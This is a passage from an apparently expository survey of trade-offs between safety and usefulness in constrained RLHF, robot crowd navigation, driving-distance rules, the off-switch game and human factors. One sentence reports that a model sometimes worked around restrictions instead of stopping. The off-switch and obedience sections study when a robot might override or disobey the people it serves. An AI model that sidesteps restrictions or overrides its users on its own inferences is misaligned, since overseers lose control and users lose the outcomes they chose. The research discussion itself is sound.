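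*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) applied the constrained approach to language models that learn from human preferences. A reply can be both helpful and harmful. If a user asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed plan answers the question better than a refusal but is far more dangerous, so a rater who can only pick one "better" reply has to weigh helpfulness against harm privately. The raters in this project instead compared replies once for helpfulness and once for harm. They also labelled a reply safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, from hate speech to violation of privacy. They agreed on 69% of helpfulness judgements and 67% of safety judgements, compared with 62% when they gave a single verdict.

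Dai and colleagues trained one model to score helpfulness and a second, the cost model, to give harmful replies a positive score and harmless replies a negative one. They then trained the language model to maximise average helpfulness, while the Lagrangian method adjusted the penalty to hold average cost below a limit. They ran three rounds of this on Alpaca-7B, a small model, and from the second round on they added prompts that had provoked harmful replies from the previous version. On their test prompts, the share of harmful replies fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. Human judges also found the final model more helpful, so the original model had been well inside the frontier between safety and helpfulness.

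They also trained with seven fixed penalties, from 0.01 to 100. The extreme penalties improved one quality but worsened the other, and even the moderate ones did worse than the adjustable penalty. This is evidence that setting a limit is a good way to find a penalty. It is weaker evidence against penalties themselves, because seven values make a coarse search and the right penalty can change as the model improves. A developer may find it easier to say how much harm is acceptable than to guess which penalty will produce that amount.

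*SafeVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result for a mobile robot that, like OpenVLA, acts on camera images and written instructions. The robot practised in simulated homes with hazards such as fragile objects packed together, a knife balanced on a table edge, hot stoves and narrow corners. Each unsafe event added to the run's cost. The comparison policy had the same kind of training without the costs.

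| Task | Success without limit | Success with limit | Cost per run without limit | Cost per run with limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find an object | 82.2% | 86.5% | 12.4 | 1.9 |
| Pick up an object | 91.2% | 92.8% | 7.1 | 0.4 |
| Fetch an object | 60.5% | 63.7% | 43.4 | 8.1 |

On every task, the limited policy dominated the comparison policy on these two measures. On tasks that were practically impossible, the comparison policy kept colliding with things and had an average cost of 71.7, against 2.2 for the limited policy. No fixed penalty that kept the policy within the limit matched the success rate of the adjustable penalty.

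Zhang and colleagues set the limit at 20% of the unsafe events that the comparison policy had caused, a common practice in the field that avoids picking an absolute number. The limit is therefore relative to a careless robot and doesn't reflect what a household would tolerate. A robot that causes eight unsafe events while fetching a cup satisfies it. A stricter limit of 10% reduced violations further and may have lowered success slightly, so the trade-off remained but began at a lower level of harm.

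A strict limit imposed suddenly can push a policy into situations that its earlier training never covered, where it loses the skill it had. *PACT* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) therefore tightens the constraints in stages for robot arms already trained on their tasks. In simulated and physical tests, violations fell by 31.0% on average and task success rose by 30.7%.

### From the average to every reply

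Dai and colleagues wanted a limit on every reply, but they limited the average instead because reinforcement learning offers no straightforward way to guarantee the safety of everything a model might write. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, show that a limit on the average can allow harmful replies. Suppose a model answers two prompts and the replies have costs of −10 and 5. The second reply is harmful, but the extremely harmless first reply offsets it, so the average is −2.5, below a limit of zero. They propose penalising max(C, 0) in place of the cost C, so that a safe reply counts as zero and cannot offset a harmful one.

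They also retested the Safe RLHF model. The cost model scored 90.58% of its replies as within the limit, while GPT-4, which rated replies to a partly different set of prompts, classed only 51.16% as safe. With the new penalty, the figures rose to 96.08% and 72.03%, and helpfulness also improved. Some of the gap between the two measures must come from the difference in prompts, and the rest reflects the fact that the cost model is only a proxy for safety.

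Editing the comparisons can remove the need for a cost model. In *SafeDPO*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) start with pairs of replies for which raters have marked the more helpful reply and labelled each as safe or unsafe. If the preferred reply is unsafe and the other is safe, they reverse the preference. If both are unsafe, they discard the pair. They then train directly on the edited preferences, and they prove that the best possible policy under this training never gives an unsafe reply, as long as the starting model has some chance of giving a safe reply to each prompt. The proof applies to an ideal solution, which a real network trained on about 27,000 pairs will only approach. The network will also reflect any mistakes in the safety labels.

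For many uses, what matters lies between the average and an absolute ban. A developer may tolerate many slightly rude replies but almost no leaked medical records. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, compare the new model with a reference model across the whole range of costs, from the most harmless replies to the most harmful. If Q(q) is the cost that a share *q* of a model's replies do not exceed, they require

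∫ max(0, Q_ref(q) − Q_new(q)) dq ≥ κ,

where the integral runs over *q* from 0 to 1 and κ is the improvement demanded. The formula adds up only the improvements. A model could therefore meet it by becoming much milder on ordinary prompts while getting worse on the worst 1%. Putting more weight on high values of *q*, as the method allows, makes that harder, because the improvement must then come from the most harmful replies.

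None of this shows whether the finished model meets its limit, and Safe RLHF does not formally guarantee that it does so even on average. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) adds a requirement that the model meet the limit with high probability.

### Limits at every moment

A car that keeps a safe distance on average may still hit the vehicle in front. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, which Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua of the driving-technology company Mobileye proposed in 2017, gives a distance that a car must keep at every moment. The idea is to assume the worst reasonable case. The car in front brakes as hard as it can. The car behind fails to respond for a short time and even speeds up during it, then brakes with at least some moderate force. The minimum gap is

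d_min = max(0, v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)² / (2·b_rear) − v_f² / (2·b_front)),

where v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the response time, *a* is the rear car's greatest acceleration during that time, b_rear is the braking it can be relied on to manage, and b_front is the hardest braking of the car in front. The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it brakes, the third its stopping distance from its new speed, and the last the distance the front car travels before it stops.

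As an example, two cars travel at 15 metres per second (54 kilometres an hour), the response time is 0.5 seconds, acceleration is at most 3 m/s² and the front car brakes at 8 m/s². If the rear car brakes at 4 m/s², the gap must be 7.9 + 34.0 − 14.1, or about 27.8 metres. A lane of 5-metre cars that keep this gap carries about 1,640 cars an hour. If the designer assumes the rear car brakes at 6 m/s², the gap shrinks to 16.5 metres and the lane carries about 2,510.

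As long as its assumptions hold, the rule prevents every collision of this type, and an inspector can check compliance from a log of speeds and distances. Nobody has to put a price on an injury. But the designer still makes a trade-off when choosing the braking value, even though that value looks like a physical fact and isn't part of the policy's objective. Choosing between 4 and 6 changes the capacity of the road by about half, and the designer has to weigh that against the chance of a wet road or worn tyres.

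No such formula covers a robot arm reaching past a wine glass. Tayal and Nambi train a network to estimate whether safety is still possible from the robot's present position. A car five metres from a wall at 100 kilometres an hour has not hit anything, but nothing the driver does can now prevent a crash. To capture this, let ℓ(s) be the safety margin in state *s*, positive when the state is safe and negative when it breaks a rule. Leaving aside a discount for later moments, the value of a state is

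V(s) = max over policies of the smallest ℓ that the policy will meet from *s* onward.

V(s) is at least zero if some way of acting keeps the robot safe from then on, and negative if every way of acting leads to a violation. During training, the robot pursues only its task wherever the network estimates that the robot's chosen action leaves safety possible, and only safety elsewhere. A vision model supplies the margin by rating each camera view on factors such as closeness to obstacles and room to manoeuvre.

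In five simulated environments, this method's violation costs were 21% to 74% lower than SafeVLA's, and its share of runs that reached the goal without any violation was 9 to 20 percentage points higher. When Tayal and Nambi instead used the same safety estimate as an ordinary penalty in every state, in one of the environments, that share fell from 54% to 33% and the violation cost rose. Making a robot more cautious in the middle of an empty room has no benefit, which helps explain why a limit that acts only near danger can improve both measures.

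Even with this method, only 32% to 68% of runs succeeded without a violation. When the researchers replaced the graded ratings with a signal that marked only collisions, violation costs in two environments fell by about 60%, but success fell from 54% to 31% in one and from 45% to 25% in the other, because the robot switched to protecting itself too early. Deciding what counts as dangerous therefore still involves a trade-off between preventing harm and completing tasks.

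### When the limit is wrong

Suppose the designer of the following-distance rule assumed that the rear car could brake at 6 m/s², but on a wet morning it manages only 4. The car keeps the required 16.5 metres and so complies with the rule, but in the worst case that the rule allows for, it hits the stopped car in front at about 34 kilometres an hour. The assumption about the front car can also fail, because a car that runs into a stationary lorry stops faster than any brakes could stop it. The guarantee holds only when these assumptions do, and nothing makes a policy that treats the limit as settled leave more room than the limit requires.

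A limit that is too strict causes a different kind of harm. A robot required to keep more clearance than a crowd ever leaves will stop moving, and in Brennan and colleagues' model, a population of agents that never takes a forbidden action dies out the first time people reward that action. Somebody has to be able to revise a prohibition, because a mistaken one applies fully to every case it covers, including those its designer never imagined, whereas a slightly wrong penalty usually produces slightly wrong behaviour.

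People often cannot write down the right limit but can recognise when a robot is about to cross it. One diner may be comfortable with a serving robot that comes within half a metre, while another wants it further away. In *Safe MPC Alignment with Human Directional Feedback* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a robot learns its limit from people's corrections. It plans its movements a short way ahead under a constraint. The designer has chosen the constraint's form, but its exact numbers are unknown. A person watches and, when worried, indicates a direction, such as "left". The method assumes that corrections point towards safety but ignores their size, since people often push too hard. Each correction rules out some of the possible numbers, and the robot continues with numbers chosen from those that remain.

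The method needs only a bounded number of corrections. If no constraint of the chosen form fits them, it reports failure, which is useful because the designer may have left out something important. In studies with two simulated games and a real robot arm that poured water, a few tens of corrections were enough. However, the learned limit depends on who gives the corrections. Someone who does not notice the child behind the counter will not correct the robot for approaching her, and someone who stands to gain from faster service may let it come too close to others.

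### Limits that nothing enforces

A delivery robot that learned in training to stay below six kilometres an hour will do so in streets that resemble its training, but a robot whose motor cannot go faster will obey the limit in every street. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) separates three grades of evidence for claims about robot safety: formal guarantees, statistical evidence and empirical results. The following-distance rule is formally guaranteed as long as its assumptions hold. The results for Safe RLHF, SafeVLA and *ShieldVLA* are empirical. They show how often a trained policy broke its limits in particular tests, and nothing in the policy prevents it from breaking them more often elsewhere.

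SafeVLA shows how this can happen. When the researchers changed the colours in the simulated homes, the robot's safety cost for fetching an object rose to 15.3 per run. Its developers had set the limit by the standard of a fifth of the comparison policy's cost, which is 8.7 on this task, so the robot no longer met that standard. It was still far less destructive than the policy trained without a limit, and changes of lighting or material hardly affected it. The limit had shaped the robot's behaviour during training, but after training no mechanism remained to raise the penalty.

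Agents that use computers can sometimes get around restrictions, because an instruction or a blocked button leaves other routes open. Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) that its model Claude had sometimes worked around restrictions instead of stopping.

Some researchers therefore enforce the limit when the policy is used rather than when it is trained. *VLSA* (2025) argues that with training alone, a robot's behaviour depends on a model's uncertain outputs, and adds a layer that applies explicit constraints while the robot is running. For language models, *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the trained model unchanged and applies the trade-off between reward and cost while the model generates text. This second approach still relies on a learned estimate of harm, so it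 can't guarantee that the limit holds.

A limit from outside the policy is stronger when it removes the ability to do the harm. An assistant without the password to the payroll system cannot change anyone's salary, however it interprets its instructions. This works for harms that a motor, a sensor or a permission system can detect. No permission system can detect whether an assistant's honest-sounding advice will ruin the person who follows it. For harms of that kind, developers can rely only on training and careful observation.

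## The view that better models of people remove most of the conflict

Some people think that most of the conflict between safety and speed would disappear if policies predicted people better. A delivery robot stops unnecessarily when it wrongly predicts that a pedestrian will cross its path, and it may hit her when it wrongly predicts that she will step aside. Correct predictions could make the robot both faster and safer. The same argument applies to what people want. An assistant that asks before deleting any file wastes its user's time, but one that never asks will eventually delete something she needed. An assistant that knew which files she needed could avoid both problems.

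### How a robot freezes in a crowd

Robots that move among pedestrians are the best-studied case. Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, describes the freezing robot problem: in a dense enough crowd, the robot stops or makes a long detour because its planner rates every way forward as unsafe, although people walk through the same crowd without trouble. It happens in four steps:

1. The planner predicts each person's path from that person's own movements, as if the robot were not there.
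2. The predictions become less certain the further ahead they reach, because small changes of speed and direction add up.
3. For each path the robot could take, the planner works out the probability of hitting somebody.
4. The planner discards every path whose probability is above a threshold. If none is left, the robot stops.

Suppose a robot 0.8 metres wide is travelling down a corridor 4 metres wide. Two people, each 0.6 metres wide, are walking towards it, one with her centre a metre from the left wall and the other a metre from the right. If the robot keeps to the middle, it has 30 centimetres to spare on each side. But people drift as they walk, so suppose the standard deviation of each walker's predicted sideways position grows by 15 centimetres for every second ahead. The collision risk on the middle path is then about 4.5% if the robot will meet the walkers in one second, 29% if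 it will meet them in two, and 44% in three. Every other path is riskier. A planner with a threshold of 5% will therefore reject any path past people who are more than about a second away. The robot could wait until these two are close, but in a busy corridor there will be others behind them.

One remedy is to make the predictions more precise. If the standard deviation stayed at 15 centimetres no matter how far ahead the planner predicted, the risk in the middle would stay at 4.5% and the robot would go. Several research groups took this approach, and Trautman agrees that it works in sparse crowds.

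It stops working when a third person walks down the middle of the corridor. Even if the planner knew all three paths exactly, no point across the corridor would be far enough from all of them for the robot to fit. Trautman proves the general result. Let f_R be the robot's path, f₁ to f_n the paths of *n* people, and z everything the robot has observed. The planner looks for the path with the lowest expected cost,

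J(f_R) = ∫ c(f_R, f₁, …, f_n) · p(f₁, …, f_n | z) df₁ … df_n,

where c adds the length of the robot's path to penalties for collisions. With perfect prediction, only one set of people's paths is possible, and J is simply the cost of avoiding those. In a room of fixed size, more people leave less free space, so the lowest possible cost rises without limit as *n* grows. Uncertainty raises it further, but removing the uncertainty does not stop the rise.

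What the calculation leaves out is that people make room. In the corridor, the robot would just fit along the right-hand wall if the nearest walker moved 10 centimetres towards the middle, as most people would without thinking about it. Trautman therefore predicts the robot and the people together:

p(f_R, f₁, …, f_n | z) ∝ ψ(f_R, f₁, …, f_n) · p(f_R | z) · p(f₁ | z) ⋯ p(f_n | z).

The model keeps the separate predictions, but ψ greatly lowers the probability of any combination of paths in which two parties come too close. For every pair at every moment, it multiplies the probability by 1 − α·exp(−d²/2h²), where d is the distance between the two and h sets how much room they keep. With α at 0.99, the factor is 0.01 if they are in the same place, 0.40 at a distance of h and 0.99 at 3h. The planner finds the most probable combination of paths, moves the robot a step along its own, and repeats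 the calculation about ten times a second. In the corridor, straight paths for everyone would now be very improbable. In the most probable combination, people shift a little and the robot passes.

Trautman rejects the alternative of predicting how people react to whichever path the robot picks, because it assumes that the robot can fully control the crowd. That assumption would make the robot obnoxious and possibly dangerous. In the joint prediction, the robot also adapts to the people. If a pedestrian keeps walking straight, each new observation lowers the predicted chance that she will yield, and the robot goes round her.

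### The dining-hall trials

Trautman tested this in a student dining hall at the California Institute of Technology during lunch. The robot had to travel 6 metres through whoever was there, at no more than 0.3 metres per second, while overhead cameras tracked the diners. Over 488 runs, Trautman compared four planners and people driving the robot remotely. The noncooperative planner used a detailed forecast of where each diner might be heading, such as the pizza counter, but didn't account for how diners would react to the robot. Two cooperative planners used joint prediction, one with a cruder forecast of each diner's route and the other with the detailed forecast. A reactive planner drove straight ahead at the highest speed it rated as safe.

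A run counted as unsafe if an observer had to stop the robot because a collision seemed imminent. The observer was Trautman, who had designed the cooperative planners, so the counts depend on the judgement of someone with a stake in the result.

The raw percentages also need adjusting, because the noncooperative planner happened to face denser crowds. The last column of the table uses each cooperative planner's failure rate at each density to estimate how it would have done in the noncooperative planner's mix of densities.

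| Planner | Runs | Unsafe runs | Unsafe runs, adjusted for crowd density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noncooperative, detailed forecast | 126 | 63.5% | 63.5% |
| Cooperative, cruder forecast | 89 | 28.1% | about 42% |
| Cooperative, detailed forecast | 108 | 19.4% | about 32% |

The adjusted figures reduce the better cooperative planner's advantage from a factor of more than three to a factor of two, which is still large. These figures are rough because that planner made only five runs in the densest crowds. The planner with the cruder forecast also did better than the noncooperative one, so allowing for people's reactions mattered more than forecasting each person's route well.

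The noncooperative planner often sent the robot along the walls to avoid the crowd, which made it more dangerous because the robot could not steer precisely enough to do that safely. The runs it finished were reasonably quick, but mostly because the crowd had already left a gap. The better cooperative planner was nearly as fast as the human drivers at most densities. The reactive planner made no progress while the average density was above 0.55 people per square metre. Above about 0.8, when diners stood almost shoulder to shoulder, even the cooperative planners failed in most runs, though the human drivers never needed an emergency stop. Better models of people therefore improved the trade-off between safety and efficiency, but not enough to match human drivers.

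If reactions matter more than individual routes, better forecasts of routes alone should help a robot little, as one experiment suggests. Poddar, Mavrogiannis and Srinivasa (2023), in *From Crowd Motion Prediction to Robot Navigation in Crowds*, gave a self-balancing robot a neural network that predicts pedestrians' movements. The network remained accurate in the laboratory, but the robot was no safer or more efficient than when it predicted that everyone would keep walking at their current velocity. *Winding Through* (2021) notes that this simple assumption can beat complex networks on standard tests of prediction, but that robots relying on it still freeze because it cannot represent cooperation.

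### Too timid and too bold in ordinary crowds

Freezing is a problem even in sparse crowds, where the gap between the planners in the dining hall was already wide. In the lowest range of densities with any unsafe runs, the noncooperative planner failed in 26% of runs and the better cooperative planner in 7%. Trautman (2017), in *Sparse Interacting Gaussian Processes*, attributes such failures to misjudging people's willingness to cooperate. A planner that underestimates it is too cautious, and one that overestimates it is too aggressive.

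*Human Robot Pacing Mismatch* (Sun, Trautman and Murphey, 2024) shows how both errors can arise at a doorway wide enough for a robot and a pedestrian to pass through at once. If the planner predicts the pedestrian's path first and plans afterwards, it predicts that she will walk straight through the middle, so the robot dodges out of her way. If it predicts both paths together but assumes that she will want as much space in the doorway as in an open room, it predicts that she will rush through ahead of the robot, and it plans an equally aggressive move. If it predicts both together and also predicts that she will accept less space as she reaches the door, both pass comfortably. The example has only one pedestrian, and the evidence the paper cites for moderate densities comes from the dining-hall experiments, so the paper is not independent confirmation. The example does explain why a single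 caution setting cannot fix the problem, because turning it down would help the robot that dodges but make the one that rushes worse.

### Trials from 2025 and 2026

More recent robots have covered longer distances among real pedestrians. In *Deploying SICNav in the Field*, Samavi, Bhutani and colleagues (2025) sent a robot around a university campus in Munich. The robot plans its own path and predicts people's reactions in a single calculation. It travelled 6.73 kilometres in just under two hours, and people had to take control 49 times, about once every 140 metres. More than half of the takeovers happened on pavements beside roads, which the researchers attribute mainly to the robot's inability to detect downward steps. The robot usually had only two or three people in view, and the preliminary results include no comparison with another planner, so they provide little evidence about the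 value of joint prediction.

Two other projects use pedestrians as guides. The robot in *Following Is All You Need* (2025) picks someone going its way, follows them, and switches to another leader if they slow down. It passed through a 150-metre campus corridor with more than 40 encounters. *HiCrowd* (2026) used a similar idea in a science museum on a holiday, often with about ten people around the robot, and reported no collisions or freezing in 20 trials, though that result is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 14%. Following uses people's skill efficiently, since the leader has already negotiated a path with everyone else.

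Simulations allow more runs and cleaner comparisons. In *Learning Robot Visual Navigation in Crowds via Intention-Aware Scene Representations* (2026), removing the component that infers pedestrians' intentions made the robot succeed less often and spend more time within 0.8 metres of people. In *TASC* (2026), Malmir, Rahmati and colleagues trained a service robot by reinforcement learning and gave it a rough estimate of how soon each pedestrian could reach it. With ten simulated pedestrians in a room 10 metres square, policies trained with this estimate hit someone in 18.4% of runs, compared with 24.2% for policies trained without it. Both kinds rarely ran out of time, so the estimate made the robot safer without making it stall.

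The main policy in that project shows how much conflict can remain. It ran out of time in fewer than 0.5% of runs, but its collision rate rose from 4.5% with five pedestrians to 17.4% with ten. Malmir and colleagues then added a rule that halted the robot whenever a collision was less than two seconds away. With ten pedestrians, collisions rose to 30.9% and timeouts to 14.0%, because people walked into the stationary robot. The simulated pedestrians steered around the robot but never slowed down for it, even though they could see it in 94% of the ten-pedestrian collisions that occurred without the rule. Real people would probably stop more often, so the rule might work better in a real lobby, and a trade-off measured in simulation can depend heavily on how readily the simulated people give way.

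The training score also encouraged the policy to keep moving, because it deducted 50 points for running out of time, the same as for hitting a pedestrian. Malmir and colleagues think this probably contributed to the collisions, and want a firm limit on the collision rate before any test with real people. Someone still has to decide how much worse it is to hit a pedestrian than to arrive late, however well the policy predicts what pedestrians will do.

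### Uncertainty about what people want

A policy can also misjudge people's goals. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies when a robot that is unsure of a person's goals should let her stop it. The robot is considering an action worth U to her. It does not know U, which may be negative, but it aims to do what is best for her. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for her decision.

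| Robot's choice | Value if she would allow the action | Value if she would stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | U | U |
| Propose and wait | U | 0 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

Suppose an assistant could delete a folder of old drafts, with a 70% chance that this is worth 10 to the user and a 30% chance that it is worth −20. Deleting the folder at once is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the assistant waits for the user's decision and she always decides correctly, waiting is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7 on average, because she allows the good deletions and prevents the bad ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with a user like this, waiting is never worse than acting at once or switching off, and is strictly better whenever the action might be either good or bad for her. In this model, accepting human control does not make the assistant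 less useful.

The result changes if the user makes mistakes. If she gives the wrong answer with probability e, waiting is worth 7 − 13e, which is better than acting as long as e is below about 46%. Now suppose the assistant is 95% sure that the deletion is good. Acting at once is worth 8.5 and waiting is worth 9.5 − 10.5e, so waiting is better only if she errs less than about 9.5% of the time. The more confident the assistant is, the more reliable its user has to be for waiting to be the better choice. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car's task is clear and a toddler is a poor judge of when to stop it, so giving her an off switch would be irresponsible.

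They also derive a general formula. If the robot's belief about U follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of waiting over the better of the other two choices is

Δ = σ²·E[π′(U)] − |μ|·P(C).

Here π(U) is the probability that the person allows an action worth U, and π′(U) is how quickly that probability rises with U. C is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is large when the robot is unsure and her decisions depend closely on what is good for her. The second is what the robot would expect to lose if she overruled it at random.

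Making a robot very uncertain so that it always waits also makes it less useful. If it is less certain than its evidence warrants, it cannot tell which action to propose, and the loss grows when it has more actions to choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) similarly concludes that too much uncertainty makes a robot inefficient, while too little gives it less reason to let an irrational person switch it off.

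The model also gives no weight to the user's time. Suppose answering each question takes time worth 2 to her. Asking about the folder of drafts is still worthwhile when the chance of a good deletion is 70%, because waiting for her answer gains 6. When the chance is 95%, waiting gains only 1 even if she never makes a mistake, so the assistant should act, although it will delete something she wanted in one case in twenty. Better knowledge of her goals would reduce both the questions and the bad deletions, as supporters of this view expect. Until the assistant has that knowledge, its designer must still balance the demands on her attention against her losses from bad deletions.

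### When to act on inferred preferences

A robot can learn a person's goals from the orders she gives over many decisions. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, compare a robot that always follows orders with one that infers preferences from them and sometimes disobeys. Each available action has features, such as its price or duration, and its value to the person is the sum of these features weighted by how much she cares about each. Only she knows the weights. She usually orders the best action but makes mistakes, and the probability that she orders action *a* is proportional to exp(Q(a)/β), where Q(a) is the action's value to her and β measures how erratic she is.

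If the model is right, the best inferring robot never does worse on average than the obedient one, because it picks the action with the highest expected value given all the person's orders so far, and her latest order is one of the options. The two do equally well only if she never makes a mistake. With experience, the inferring robot follows orders only when they are best for her. A more erratic person eventually gains more from this robot, though the robot takes longer to learn her preferences because her orders are less informative. All of this gain comes from disobedience, since a robot that always obeys can do no better than her orders.

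If an assistant's model of a person leaves out something she cares about, overriding her orders can serve her worse than simply obeying them. Suppose a traveller keeps ordering a train that is slower and more expensive than the alternative because it stops at a station with a lift. If her travel assistant's model includes only price and journey time, no weights on these can explain her choice. The assistant treats her orders as mistakes and books the fast train, which takes her to a station with only stairs. In simulations by Milli and colleagues, robots that lacked relevant features disobeyed too often and could do worse than purely obedient ones. Robots with extra, irrelevant features obeyed more often than they needed to, but still ended up doing better than obedient ones. A designer who is unsure which features matter should therefore err towards including more.

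Milli and colleagues also propose a test for missing features. The robot obeys its first few orders, for example ten, and estimates the person's preferences from each order separately. If the robot's model has the right features, the preferences estimated from an order should nearly always make that order the best choice. If they often don't, the model is probably missing a feature and the robot should keep obeying. In the simulations, a robot with this test did better than one without it when features were missing, and just as well when they were not.

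The test is useful because the assistant only needs to know that its model cannot explain the orders, not what the model is missing. But it will not catch every error. If the traveller's usual train happened to be the cheapest, the assistant would conclude that she was saving money, pass the test, and book her the wrong train when prices changed. For now, Milli and colleagues recommend designing robots that err on the side of obedience.

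### Who makes way

A robot that depends on cooperation can be dangerous when people don't cooperate. In the corridor, the robot fits only if the nearest walker moves 10 centimetres, and she may be looking at her phone. The dining-hall robot could safely misjudge whether people would yield because it moved slowly enough to stop almost at once. A car travelling at 15 metres per second and braking at 4 m/s² needs 28 metres to stop, so its planner must correctly predict whether someone will yield long before she does. People may also take advantage of a machine that gives way. One diner kept moving in front of the robot as it turned to find a way out.

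A robot can ask people to move instead of waiting. In *L2B*, Nishimura and Yonetani (2020) trained a simulated robot that could beep to clear its path. They treated the encounter as a social dilemma. If the robot and the crowd both give way, everyone moves reasonably well. A robot that always gives way is slow, and one that beeps all the time disrupts the flow until nobody has room to move. The training score therefore deducts points for beeping at people nearby, and more for coming too close to them.

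| Pedestrians | Collisions without beeping | Collisions with beeping | Timeouts without beeping | Timeouts with beeping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.2% | 2.0% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| 10 | 4.6% | 8.6% | 3.2% | 0.4% |
| 15 | 6.4% | 11.8% | 15.8% | 0.2% |
| 20 | 18.4% | 9.4% | 11.6% | 0.0% |

With 10 or 15 pedestrians, the beeping robot finished more trips but collided almost twice as often. With 20, it finished more trips and collided less often. The trade-off in the smaller crowds doesn't show in the averages over all four crowd sizes, where the collision rates are almost the same, at 8.1% and 7.9%, and the beeping robot hardly ever runs out of time.

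The figures also exclude the time pedestrians lose by stepping aside for the robot. The simulated pedestrians always moved away when the robot beeped, but a real crowd might include someone who is deaf, or who uses a walking frame and cannot move quickly. A robot can look efficient because it shifts its delays onto other people. If its operator counts only deliveries per hour, better predictions of who will step aside will help the robot shift delays onto them more often.

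Sometimes the robot's user should decide whether to ask. In *Beyond Omakase*, Kamikubo, Kayukawa and colleagues (2025) had 13 blind people walk through a crowded museum in Japan with a guide robot. Participants often asked the robot what was around them and then chose to deal with the crowd themselves. They also wanted it to explain its movements and alert bystanders when needed. A planner that silently found the smoothest path would have taken away a decision they wanted to make.

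Some conflicts would remain even if the robot could predict everyone perfectly. Suppose a robot and five people arrive at a doorway that only one can pass through at a time. The robot loses 10 seconds if it waits, and the five people lose 3 seconds each, or 15 in total, if it goes first. Even if they all know exactly what the others want and will do, someone has to wait. Such cases don't arise in the off-switch game because its robot serves one person and nobody else is affected. In the earlier example of the user who wanted an elderly neighbour's password, an assistant that understood the user perfectly would write a more convincing message.

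## The view that people's reactions decide how safe a policy is

A pedestrian who has watched self-driving taxis stop for her a hundred times will cross the road differently from someone who has never encountered one. The taxis have changed her behaviour, so even a perfect model of how people crossed last year will predict her movements wrongly. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, conclude from such cases that safety is a property of the people and the machine together, so testing the machine alone cannot establish it. A safeguard that makes the machine more cautious can still make the whole system less safe if it wears out people's attention or rewards them for taking risks.

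### What automation leaves for people to do

Much of this argument comes from industrial control rooms. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, observed that designers often automate a plant because they consider its operators unreliable, then leave those operators the tasks the designers couldn't automate. Usually the operators must monitor the automatic system and take over when it fails. Even highly motivated people cannot keep watching a display on which little happens for more than about half an hour. Making them keep a log doesn't help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An alarm can replace this monitoring, but somebody still has to notice if the alarm breaks.

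Taking over is no easier, because operators lose skills they don't use, and a failure usually calls for unusual actions that take more skill than normal. If the computer also decides faster than the operator can, and weighs more factors, she cannot check its decisions as it makes them. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get the least practice. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply the same reasoning to AI agents, arguing that long use of an agent weakens the judgement a person needs to oversee it.

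In 2009, the safety researcher Erik Hollnagel formulated the efficiency–thoroughness trade-off principle, which offers a reason why conscientious people take shortcuts. According to the principle, people have limited time, so they become less thorough under pressure to produce and produce less under pressure to be safe. They keep taking shortcuts because most end well.

Suppose a programmer's agent asks permission before every command, one request in 10,000 is dangerous, and reading a request properly takes 19 seconds longer than clicking "allow". She would spend about 53 extra hours reading for each dangerous command she caught. If repairing the damage from that command would take her ten hours, she is better off clicking "allow" without reading. Her employer's customers, whose records the command might delete, would be better off if she read the requests, but they have no influence over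 how carefully she does. A designer who counts every permission prompt as a safety check is assuming that she will read each one properly.

### The crossing game

Safeguards can also change people's incentives. *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (Millard-Ball, 2016) compares an encounter between a pedestrian and a car to the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. On most streets today, pedestrians give way even when they have the right of way, because they have far more to lose and the driver may be drunk or distracted. But if a car always yields, a pedestrian can step out and expect it to stop, as long as it has room to brake.

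Let *b* be the time she saves by stepping out instead of waiting for a gap, *q* the probability that the car fails to stop, and *H* the harm of being hit, expressed as the time she would give up to avoid it. Stepping out is worthwhile when

b > q·H.

In an invented example, *b* is 20 seconds and *H* is 5,000 hours, or 18 million seconds. If one human driver in 50,000 fails to stop, stepping out has an expected loss of 360 seconds, so she waits. If one self-driving car in 5 million fails to stop, the expected loss is 3.6 seconds, and she gains 16.4 seconds on average by stepping out. She steps out once the risk falls below about 1 in 900,000.

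Suppose a car is on a trip that would take 10 minutes without interruptions. It passes 20 people waiting to cross, and each one who steps out delays it by 10 seconds. Two of them step out whatever the risk, but once people have learned that self-driving cars always yield, 15 of the 20 step out.

| Traffic | People's habits | People who step out per trip | Trip time | People hit per million trips |
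|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human drivers only | Old | 2 | 10 min 20 s | 40 |
| Self-driving cars only | Old | 2 | 10 min 20 s | 0.4 |
| Self-driving cars only | New | 15 | 12 min 30 s | 3 |
| 70% self-driving | Old | 2 | 10 min 20 s | 12 |
| 70% self-driving | New | 15 | 12 min 30 s | 92 |

When every car drives itself, the new habits add more than two minutes to the trip, and the cars hit 7.5 times as many people as a developer would have predicted from tests on people with the old habits. The street is still much safer than it was with human drivers. In mixed traffic, if people step out in front of every car, more than twice as many are hit as before the self-driving cars arrived. The same software reduces injuries by about 70% in a town where people keep their old habits.

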